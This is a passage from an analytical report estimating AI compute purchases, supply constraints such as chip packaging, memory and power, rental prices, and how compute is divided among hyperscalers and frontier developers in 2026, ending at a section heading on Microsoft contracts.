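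The four companies probably bought about two thirds of these 10–13 million H100e, or 7–9 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that they and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute. The four companies' capital spending rose about 78% in 2026. If each dollar also bought 30% more compute, they bought 2.3 times as much as the year before (1.78 × 1.3), or 15–20 million H100e.

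The bottom-up estimate of 15 million is at the low end of that range, partly because it assumes that all the new capacity uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* shows Nvidia selling 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, about 66% of the total, compared with 976,000 for Google and 221,000 for Amazon. If custom chips fill 40% of the four companies' new capacity and provide 23% more compute per dollar, the estimate rises by about 9%, to 16.5 million.

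Vera Rubin adds a similar amount. If it accounts for 15% of the AI budget and Blackwell chips account for the rest, the central estimate rises from 15 million to almost 17 million. The two adjustments together bring it to about 18 million.

The calculation could overestimate or underestimate the number of chips because it assumes that every dollar is split between chips and the site around them in a fixed proportion. Some of the money pays for buildings that later chips will fill, while many of this year's chips go into buildings that already exist.

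These two effects nearly cancel out if the four companies spend about 60% of their budgets on servers and networking, as their third-quarter figures suggest. That share is close to the 58% of a finished Blackwell site's cost that goes to computing hardware. A company that spends a larger share on equipment is mostly filling existing buildings, and gets more chips for its money this year. Microsoft appears to be doing this, with about three quarters of its third-quarter spending going to short-lived assets.

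The sales-based estimate may be too high, because it uses the long-run 30% improvement even though memory became more expensive that year and most Nvidia buyers were still receiving Blackwell systems. With a 10% improvement, the range falls to 13–17 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the source of the sales figures, states that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

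### What Nvidia's revenue says about volume

More recently, Nvidia's data center revenue slightly more than doubled, from $131.4 billion in the nine months ending in October 2025 to about $272 billion in the same months of 2026. The 2026 total consists of $107.6 billion (Nvidia) for the quarter ending in October, $89.0 billion (Nvidia, 2026) for the quarter ending in July, and about $75 billion for the quarter ending in April, which follows from the July quarter's 18% growth. If each dollar bought at least as much compute as before, the compute Nvidia sold at least doubled too.

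Nvidia's revenue is an imperfect measure of volume because the company does not disclose how many systems it sells. It gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for Vera Rubin (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). The new systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter, which would be about 2,200 racks, or 1.3 million H100e, at Foxconn's price of $9.1 million per rack. The true number could be higher, because other companies assemble the racks and keep part of that price, so Nvidia receives less than $9.1 million for each one.

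Nvidia reports how much of its revenue comes from hyperscale customers. In the quarter to October, it was $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The earlier reports imply about $49 billion and $43 billion for the two previous quarters. Nvidia forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January. If the mix of customers stays the same, hyperscalers will account for about $67 billion of that. They would then spend about $220 billion with Nvidia over the full financial year, which runs one month behind the calendar year.

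About 82% of Nvidia's data center revenue has come from computing products and the rest from networking. That leaves about $180 billion for chips. At $17,400 per H100e, the middle of the GB300 price range, this buys about 10 million H100e. Some of these chips probably went to Oracle or other large buyers outside the four companies.

Custom chips make up the rest. Google and Amazon would add almost 5 million H100e in a year at their late-2025 rate, and nearly 10 million at double that rate. Alphabet's capital spending more than doubled in 2026, so a large increase in TPU purchases is plausible, although some TPUs now go to outside buyers. Adding custom chips to the Nvidia total gives 15–20 million H100e, the same range as the estimate from worldwide sales.

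The four companies are therefore buying nearly as much AI compute in 2026 as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. Nvidia's data center revenue from customers outside its hyperscale group rose 195% in a year, to $47.5 billion in the latest quarter, while hyperscale revenue rose about 70%. At the same price per H100e, those other customers would receive about 8 million H100e over Nvidia's financial year. That estimate excludes AI chips sold by AMD and Huawei.

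Total sales of 25–30 million H100e in 2026 would bring the world's cumulative purchases to 45–50 million, or 2.3 to 2.5 times the total a year earlier. That growth would be within the range of two to three times that Epoch AI expected, but slower than the average since 2022, which *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives as 3.3 times a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1).

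## What delays chips between purchase and use

Some of the 25–30 million H100e of chips sold in 2026 will not be running by December. Each processor has to be joined to its memory (a step called advanced packaging), built into a server and connected to power, and a shortage at any step delays the rest. In late 2026, the clearest evidence of a shortage is in advanced packaging, though memory is scarce too. Power mainly limits how many new sites can open in 2027 and later.

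### The steps from order to service

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processors for Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium on silicon wafers. Three other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC's packaging process, called CoWoS, mounts the processor and the HBM side by side on a thin base that connects them. Server manufacturers then build the packages into racks and ship them. At the data center, technicians connect the racks to power, cooling and the network, and test them for faulty parts.

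The times below are approximate, and several of the steps overlap.

| Step | Main companies | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC | 3–4 months per wafer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | several months, alongside the wafers |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with Amkor and Intel as alternatives | weeks, but 7–9 months or more to obtain new equipment |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | weeks |
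| Installation and testing | cloud companies and their contractors | weeks to 3 months |
| Grid connection for a new site | utilities and grid operators | often several years |

Installation has become faster. In May 2025, CoreWeave, a neocloud (a company that specializes in renting out AI chips), said it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it. By late 2025, Epoch AI notes, this had fallen to "within weeks". The full delay between a chip's sale and its use is longer, because many chips go to a server manufacturer first.

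### How much compute a lag removes

Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running if chips start work one quarter after sale, and about 12 million if they take two quarters. The extra quarter lowers the estimate by 4 million H100e, more than twice the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using at the time.

The effect is this large because sales were growing quickly. When the total number of chips sold triples in a year, it grows by about 32% a quarter, so at any time a large share of all the chips ever sold is only a few months old. The same delay would matter less if sales were growing more slowly.

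The delay between purchase and use slows the growth of operating compute only if the delay is getting longer. If cumulative sales reach 45–50 million H100e by the end of 2026 and chips still take one quarter to come into use, about 36–40 million will be running, or 2.3 to 2.5 times as many as a year earlier. If the delay has grown to two quarters, with the same sales, only about 29–32 million will be running, or roughly twice as many as a year earlier.

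### Packaging and wafers

On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, an analyst asked about EMIB-T, a competing packaging method from Intel. Chief executive C.C. Wei replied that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's method because customers who package their chips elsewhere can still buy more wafers from TSMC. Companies seldom encourage customers to use a competitor, so his answer is stronger evidence of a shortage than an ordinary claim of high demand.

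In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC was still short of capacity for packaging and for its two most advanced types of wafer, 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer. Nvidia and Apple continued to take most of the available capacity. Amazon's chip division had recently secured more 3-nanometer wafers after preparing more AI chip designs for production.

TSMC is expanding its packaging capacity quickly, but estimates of that capacity come from the trade press and are not firm. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese news report, gives 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. An earlier article, Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), attributes its figure to market rumors. Going from 130,000 to 200,000 would be a 54% increase.

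The number of finished packages will grow more slowly than the number of wafers because packages are getting larger. Chip designers measure packages in multiples of the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print at once (about 860 square millimeters). According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, the company already mass-produces packages five times the limit and is developing versions nine and 14 times the limit. A standard wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, enough for at most 16 packages of the current size, nine of the next and five of the largest.

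If TSMC doubled its capacity while all its customers moved from the fivefold to the ninefold size, it could make only about 12% more packages. Each would hold more silicon, so total compute would still roughly double.

In July, Chen put delivery times for packaging machines at seven to nine months or more, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* mentions eight months. Machines that TSMC orders in December 2026 would arrive in July 2027 at the earliest. Equipment makers were still waiting in July for TSMC to divide up its orders, and some feared late deliveries. But TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that month that the company did not foresee any bottlenecks in its expansion, because it plans with its suppliers well in advance.

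A 20% increase in packaging prices would have little effect on what the hyperscalers pay for chips. Even if packaging made up a fifth of a B200's $6,400 production cost, the increase would add only about $260 per chip. The hyperscalers would willingly pay that to get more chips, but paying more adds no packaging capacity until the machines arrive.

Wafer factories take even longer. In October, TSMC announced another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan, that should start volume production in the first half of 2028, about 15 to 20 months after the announcement. TSMC also moved up the date for its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027. Until then, the company can convert machines from its older 5-nanometer process and get more wafers from its existing factories.

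TSMC also has reason to build cautiously. Wei told analysts that customers are sincere about the chips they need, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because their aggressive plans add up to more than the market will buy. Some of the apparent shortage may therefore come from companies that each expect to win the same business. Even so, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It planned to spend 10–20% of this, or about $6–13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and other items. That is less than 2% of the four hyperscalers' capital spending, much of which depends on TSMC's packaging.

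Shortages have also spread to simpler chips, although accounts differ on how far. At the end of July, *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) described price increases at factories that use older processes and at independent packaging companies. Two weeks earlier, Wei said demand for older processes was not that strong outside a few areas, such as power-management chips and image sensors. Both accounts can be right, because AI servers need large numbers of power-management chips.

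### Memory

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large volumes, and they can increase output quickly only by making less ordinary memory. HBM takes up roughly three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory of the same capacity, so switching production lines to HBM removes much more memory from the market for PCs, phones and ordinary servers than it adds for AI. This explains why Microsoft is paying more for all kinds of memory, and why TSMC expected weaker demand for consumer devices as component prices rose.

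Profit margins show how scarce memory has become. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, which means the company charges about seven times what its products cost to make. TSMC, with a gross margin of 67.7%, charges about three times its costs.

Wei said that TSMC avoids sudden price increases because its customers could not survive them, so TSMC's shortage leads mainly to waiting lists. Memory companies have let prices rise much further, so a hyperscaler can usually get memory by outbidding PC makers, but no bid can get it more CoWoS capacity than TSMC has. The difference in price increases therefore does not prove that memory is scarcer than packaging. For AI chips in late 2026, packaging is more likely to limit volume and memory to raise costs.

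### Power, transformers and turbines

A data center can take two to three years to build, but the grid around it often takes longer to expand. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years to build. It also found that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years, and warned that grid problems could delay around 20% of planned data center projects.

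Grid operators have also had trouble finding enough power plants. PJM runs the grid across 13 US states, including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Its December 2025 auction for generating capacity in the year starting June 2027 fell about 6.6 GW short of PJM's reliability target. That is almost half of the 13.7 GW of AI capacity that the four companies' 2026 budgets could pay for worldwide. The shortfall does not stop data centers from connecting, but it makes PJM more likely to ask them to bring their own power or use less at peak times.

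Companies that want to generate their own electricity from gas face another queue, for turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 GW, or four years of production at its target of 20 GW a year. Shortages of electricians can also delay projects, but they vary widely by location.

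Microsoft's experience shows how the main constraint can change. In late 2025, chief executive Satya Nadella said the company's biggest problem was a lack of power and finished buildings, and that it could end up with chips it couldn't plug in. By the third quarter of 2026, most of its capital spending was going to processors and other short-lived assets. The company reportedly added 24 data centers that quarter, so it now appears to have more buildings to fill.

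An analyst asked Wei in July whether chips might end up waiting for data centers. Wei answered that TSMC checks the buildings, locations and racks to make sure its chips do not go into storage. His answer is weaker evidence than his admission about packaging, because TSMC benefits if investors believe that customers can use all its chips. But TSMC does have a good reason to check, since it would suffer if customers stockpiled chips and then stopped ordering.

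The warnings about power and the statements about packaging mostly concern different years. Chips that arrive in December 2026 will go to sites whose owners arranged power in 2024 or earlier, and TSMC's packaging capacity determines how many arrive. Sites that companies are planning now will need power in 2028 or later, when TSMC expects to have much more capacity. Power shortages are also local, while a packaging shortage affects every buyer in the world. A company can have racks waiting for power in Virginia and powered halls without chips in Texas at the same time.

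### Microsoft's delayed deliveries

In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 capital spending forecast by $5 billion because of late deliveries from other companies. 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that some contracts for GPU capacity had been delayed until the first half of 2027. Microsoft expected its spending to grow faster in that period as the capacity arrived.

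The delay had already affected the third quarter, when Microsoft spent $45.2 billion after forecasting more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). The shortfall of about $5 billion matches the cut for the full year, so Microsoft apparently does not expect to catch up before January.

Late starts on rented capacity can change the forecast, because Microsoft counts the whole amount of a finance lease as capex in the period when the lease starts. Lease accounting also explains Microsoft's larger cut in July, from $190 billion to $175 billion. *微软下调全年资本支出预期，投资Anthropic获益32亿美元* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft expected more of its data center leases to be operating leases, which do not count as capex. The July cut therefore did not mean less compute, but the $5 billion cut in October meant that some compute would arrive later.

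The delayed capacity is small compared with the total. If the entire $5 billion went to Blackwell racks at Bernstein's price, it would buy about 270,000 H100e, or less than 2% of what the four companies' 2026 budgets could buy. The true amount could be larger, because delays to operating leases would not appear in the forecast.

Results from IREN, a neocloud, suggest how such delays happen. IREN had aimed to reach annualized revenue of more than $4 billion from its AI cloud by the end of 2026. It moved the target to January 2027, or possibly the end of February, and blamed a customer's design change and its suppliers' schedules. IREN did not name the customer, but CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment at IREN's sites, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). If Microsoft was that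 customer, its own request caused part of the delay, and neither packaging nor the grid was responsible.

Changing a cluster's network before customers start using it can be worth the delay, because the network affects how well thousands of chips work together and replacing it later would mean shutting the cluster down. But for IREN, which earned $200 million from its AI cloud in the third quarter, each month of delay postpones at least $270 million of revenue.

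### Ways around the delays and what they cost

Companies that cannot wait for a grid connection can generate power on site, usually from natural gas. This often costs more than grid power, but leaving chips idle costs even more. The computing hardware in a 1 GW Blackwell site costs about $20 billion and, over a six-year life, loses about $850 million of value each quarter whether or not it is running. Bernstein estimates that electricity costs about $325 million a quarter. A company with chips in storage would therefore benefit from on-site power even at twice the price of grid power. If on-site power let it start a year early, it could pay that price for about two and a half years before the extra electricity cost outweighed the savings.

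On-site generation is less worthwhile for a company that has not yet bought its chips, since it can order them later. It also brings pollution and permit disputes. When xAI used gas turbines to start its first data center in Memphis quickly, it faced local opposition and the threat of a lawsuit. Large turbines are back-ordered for years, so companies in a hurry often have to use smaller units, which burn more fuel for the same electricity.

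Leasing a site saves construction time if the landlord already has a building and a power connection. But the tenant pays the landlord a profit, commits for many years and has less control over the schedule. The building may also not suit later chips, which need more power and cooling per rack.

Renting from a neocloud can be faster still, because the neocloud supplies the chips as well as the building. Some neoclouds, including IREN, began as bitcoin miners and already had large grid connections when demand for AI surged. In such cases, renting puts unused power to use. It does not ease the packaging shortage, because a chip that goes to IREN for Microsoft's use is unavailable to other buyers.

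The price also includes the neocloud's financing costs. Many neoclouds have large debts and pay more to borrow than Microsoft does. In November, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with these suppliers, including CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda, Nscale and IREN. EconoTimes, citing CNBC, says Microsoft had not decided which of them to stop using. It adds that a Microsoft spokesperson did not confirm the review.

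### GPU rental prices

Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and late May, according to Epoch AI, which thought demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. A developer with a fixed budget renting at the new price would get about 23% fewer hours. Developers with long contracts at older prices would not be affected until they needed more capacity.

The increase is more striking because rents for a given chip normally fall as newer chips offer more compute per dollar. If rents had tracked the long-run improvement in compute per dollar of 30% a year, they would have dropped about 10% between January and May. Actual rents in May were about 45% above that level.

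Around the same time, two Epoch AI researchers estimated in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing three- to fourfold. The comparison is rough, and a gap that wide could not last long without much higher prices or rationing. Epoch AI's November estimate of 4.6-fold growth in the capacity to run agents suggests that supply has since grown somewhat faster, but still less than half as fast as the estimate for demand.

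The 30% figure is more than six months old, and later evidence about rental prices is indirect. TSMC's packaging shortage continued into September, and in October the company raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from slightly above 40% to about 44%. Nvidia's planned price adjustment in early 2027 will probably raise the cost of offering new capacity for rent. Microsoft's reported review of its neocloud suppliers suggests less upward pressure on rents, since a company desperate for GPUs would be unlikely to consider giving any up unless it had found cheaper ones. Rents are probably still higher than at the start of 2026, but the increase could by now be well above or below 30%.

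## Who owns AI compute and who uses it

Five companies owned most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while the five leading frontier developers probably used less than half of it. Google and Meta are in both groups, but their AI labs share the companies' chips with advertising, search and, at Google, outside cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and each uses about as much as Google's or Meta's AI lab.

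### The owners

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and TPUs made up almost 4 million of them. Microsoft had about 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million, mostly in Nvidia chips.

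CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, owned about 850,000 H100e, and xAI about 550,000. Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the world total, counting only official purchases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* separately estimates that smugglers brought another 0.3–1.6 million H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, which would raise China's share to roughly 7–13%. Epoch AI later used customs records to estimate that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

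Custom chips are easy to assign to owners. Through 2025, Epoch AI counts every TPU as Google's and every Trainium as Amazon's. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia rarely names its buyers, but it does tell investors that its largest customers as a group provided about half of its data center revenue in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the companies. Those estimates gave Microsoft 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue through 2024, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each.

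Epoch AI then checks the results against capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's part of Meta's budget would have shrunk during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. The last step adjusts for discounts. If hyperscalers make up half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else, the average price is 95% of the full price and theirs is 90%. They therefore get about 6% more chips per dollar than the average buyer (0.95 ÷ 0.90).

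The analysts' figures are the weakest part of this estimate because most of them date from 2024 or early 2025, but an error in them would not change the overall picture. By this method, the five companies own about 60% of all Nvidia compute. If the true figure were 50%, their share of the world total would fall from 71% to about 65%. Google would probably still rank first, since the low end of its range, about 4.25 million H100e, is well above the estimate for Microsoft.

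### How much the five developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute each developer used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (millions of H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
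| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Epoch AI produces the intervals by giving each uncertain input a range of plausible values, drawing from those ranges at random many times, and reporting the middle 90% of the results. Setting the ranges involved some guesswork, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). An interval can be too narrow if Epoch AI was overconfident when it set the ranges.

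The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most certain because almost all of its compute was in two data centers near Memphis whose chip counts the company has described, but Epoch AI gives a slightly higher figure in its documentation, 635,000 H100e with an interval of 587,000–787,000. Meta's interval is wide because the company does not disclose how it divides its chips between its AI lab and its advertising business.

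### From OpenAI's gigawatts to H100-equivalents

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity over several years. Epoch AI converts those figures into compute.

| End of year | Power (GW) | H100e | H100e per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | about 515,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | about 643,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | about 917,000 |

OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year, while its compute roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more computation per watt. The early power figures are imprecise because OpenAI appears to have rounded them to the nearest 0.1 GW, so 0.2 GW could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW.

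OpenAI has not said which chips it uses, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of server and network power. A GB200 chip needs about 2.1 kilowatts but counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e). One gigawatt can therefore run about 690,000 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1.2 million if they are GB200s.

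OpenAI added 1.3 GW in 2025. That much power could run 0.9 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 1.6 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI added about 1.36 million H100e, which implies that Blackwell chips took roughly two thirds of the new power.

The largest uncertainty is what OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they cover only computing equipment, which is how technology companies usually quote power. If they also cover cooling and other site equipment, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025.

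OpenAI's spending supports the higher figure. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which at that year's rental prices implies about 1.64 million H100e by December. The same method gives 506,000 for the end of 2024, well above the 386,000 estimated from power. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power estimates and 3.2-fold by the spending estimates.

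Epoch AI had to base its estimate of Anthropic's compute on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It also assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Blackwell, used about half of that power.

Anthropic's spending suggests a lower figure, but the higher estimate is more plausible. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, or 42% as much as OpenAI. If each dollar had bought both companies the same amount of compute, Anthropic would have had only about 0.73 million H100e, less than the low end of its interval. But two Amazon sites alone probably supplied it with 0.5–0.7 million, and it also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs. Its spending probably understates its compute because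 Trainium chips and TPUs cost less for the same speed and because much of its growth may have come late in the year.

The table also counts the two companies' compute differently. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but leaves out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. Adding Microsoft's compute could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e. The compute that Anthropic's cloud partners use to run its models is only about 10% of Anthropic's total.

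### How Google divides its chips

Google owns enough chips to give DeepMind far more compute than any other developer has. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had the use of only about a third of them at the end of 2025, in three steps:

1. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which about 69%, or 3.4 million, were running.
2. About half of the running chips served Google Cloud, and half served the rest of the company.
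3. DeepMind's work took about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half.

DeepMind's share of the running chips is then:

(0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

That gives about 1.58 million H100e. The calculation counts all use of DeepMind's Gemini models, including some that DeepMind does not manage itself.

Google's finance chief disclosed the even split in the second step but did not say whether it was measured in chips, power or money. Google Cloud rents chips to outside companies, including Anthropic, and also runs Gemini for business customers. Epoch AI counts only the Gemini work as DeepMind's, so the split does not separate DeepMind's use from everyone else's.

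The percentages in the third step rest on indirect evidence. For the cloud half, Epoch AI compares Google with its competitors. It believes that Anthropic and OpenAI each sold more AI to businesses than Google did, and Anthropic used less than 1 million H100e for all its inference. Gemini's business customers therefore probably used less than 1 million of the 1.6–2 million H100e in the cloud half.

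For the other half, the best evidence is a line in Alphabet's accounts that mainly covers shared AI research. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on it in 2025, equal to almost 90% of OpenAI's research and development budget. OpenAI had about 900,000 H100e for research and development. A similar amount at DeepMind would be just over half of Google's chips outside Google Cloud, not counting those that run Gemini in consumer products. The true amount could be higher because Google pays less than OpenAI for the same computing speed, or lower because some of the $16.8 billion went to legal costs, philanthropy and other things unrelated to AI.

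SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training alone uses about 40% of Google's total compute. That is hard to reconcile with the even split between Google Cloud and the rest of Google. Training takes place outside Google Cloud, so it would use 80% of the non-Cloud half and leave 10% of Google's total compute for search, advertising, maps, translation and the consumer version of Gemini.

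Epoch AI therefore estimates DeepMind's share of Google's running compute at between 32% and 67%. If Google had 3.4 million H100e running, DeepMind would have 1.1–2.3 million of them. Fixing the share at 46% and varying the size of the running fleet instead gives a somewhat narrower range of 1.2–2.1 million. A clearer statement from Google about its internal allocation would therefore improve the estimate more than a better count of its chips.

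### Why the five probably used less than half

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the 16 million H100e running worldwide if chips start running one quarter after sale, or 51% of the 12 million if they start two quarters after.

But a longer delay also lowers the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, since Epoch AI calculates those from chips their parent companies bought. With a delay of two quarters, DeepMind's estimate falls to about 1.26 million and Meta's to about 0.84 million. The five would then have had 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of the total. If their combined estimate were only 6–7% too low, they would have had more than half.

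The conclusion is much safer with the shorter delay. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, their total was probably between 5.2 and 7.5 million, or 33–47% of what was running. The share would reach 55% only if all five were near the top of their intervals. However, the errors are not fully independent, because the DeepMind and Meta figures depend on the same estimates of Nvidia's sales.

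Epoch AI's data allow only a partial account of the other chips. The table below assumes the one-quarter delay.

| User at the end of 2025 | Millions of H100e |
|---|---|
| The five frontier developers | 6.1 |
| Google's products that do not use DeepMind's models | 0.7 |
| Meta's recommender systems and other core business | 0.8 |
| Chinese companies, from official purchases | about 1.0 |
| All other users | about 7.4 |
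| Total | 16 |

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads a person sees, need a lot of compute because they make trillions of predictions a day. Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertising, so a small improvement in these predictions can be worth billions of dollars. This gives their advertising teams a strong case when they compete with the companies' AI labs for chips.

The largest group is also the least understood. Epoch AI does not fully break it down, but suggests it includes smaller developers of language models and companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Others use AI chips for image and audio generation, biology and robotics. Tesla, for example, reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, mainly for self-driving cars. Ordinary cloud customers rent chips for many of these purposes, and Microsoft and Amazon also have their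 own AI labs and products.

Surprisingly, these users could have had more compute than the five leading developers combined. But part of the 7.4 million may not have been running. Assuming a two-quarter delay, the same calculation leaves only about 4 million.

### How secure the ranking is

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is uncertain. If each estimate is treated as an independent lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the published intervals give OpenAI about a 60% chance of having had more compute. Counting the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models as OpenAI's compute could raise this to just over 80%.

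By the same method, OpenAI had about a 92% chance of being ahead of Anthropic. The real chance is probably higher because the two estimates share some errors. Epoch AI warns that two intervals can overlap even when the order is fairly certain, if the same mistake would move both estimates in the same direction. For example, OpenAI probably measured both companies' power the same way in its memo, so if its gigawatts included cooling, both estimates would be too high and OpenAI would still be ahead. OpenAI also raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025.

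Third place is less certain, with about a two-in-three chance that Anthropic had more compute than Meta's lab. SpaceXAI was very likely fifth, because the top of its interval is below the median estimates for the other four.

### What has changed in 2026

As of late November, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* listed no update to the September estimates. Its newer data on spending and chip shipments suggest that the order may already have changed.

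Anthropic has probably closed much of the gap with OpenAI in compute spending. Josh You estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $6.8 billion it spent on cloud computing in all of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, or an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. On that basis, Anthropic spent about 80% as much as OpenAI, up from 42% the year before. The ratio of their chips may be different because the two companies pay different prices.

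SpaceXAI's compute has grown too, though by less than that of its parent company, SpaceX. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX's two Memphis sites had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, but SpaceX was renting part of that to Anthropic, which left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million. SpaceX has since agreed to rent more chips to Google.

*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than half of all the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. Some of these chips now go to other companies, so Epoch AI can no longer assign all of them to Google.

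The five largest owners' share of AI compute has probably changed little, although Nvidia's sales to other customers have grown faster than its sales to hyperscalers. If Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft buy 17.5 million of the 27.5 million H100e sold in 2026 (the middle of the ranges estimated earlier) and Oracle buys another 1–2 million, the five will own 69–71% of the world's AI compute at the end of the year.

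## How OpenAI and Anthropic obtain capacity from Amazon and other suppliers

Many of the companies that rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic have also bought their shares or lent them money. By the end of July 2026, Amazon had invested $50 billion in OpenAI and $18 billion in Anthropic, and the two developers had agreed to spend about $248 billion with AWS.

### Amazon's contract with OpenAI

OpenAI signed its first large contract with AWS in November 2025, for $38 billion over several years. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would expand the contract by $100 billion over eight years and that Amazon would invest $50 billion in the company. Amazon would invest $15 billion at the start and the other $35 billion if certain conditions were met, which the announcement did not specify. According to GeekWire, the investment was part of a $110 billion funding round that also included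 Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

Under the larger contract, OpenAI committed to use about 2 GW of Trainium capacity, slightly more than the 1.9 GW it had from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. The capacity will include both Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips, and Amazon expects to start delivering Trainium4 in 2027. In Amazon's version of the announcement, Jassy said he was excited about OpenAI's decision to "go big" on Trainium and the chance to invest.

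If OpenAI used the full 2 GW for all eight years, $100 billion would come to $6.25 billion per gigawatt per year. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of Blackwell chips costs $8.5 billion a year, so OpenAI's price looks low, as expected with Trainium. The real price is probably higher because the capacity will arrive gradually.

Analysts at William Blair, an investment bank, estimated that the deal could bring AWS about $17 billion a year. GeekWire attributes this to the added $100 billion, but that would be only $12.5 billion a year over eight years. The estimate matches the full $138 billion spread over the same period.

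### How a new Microsoft contract cleared the way

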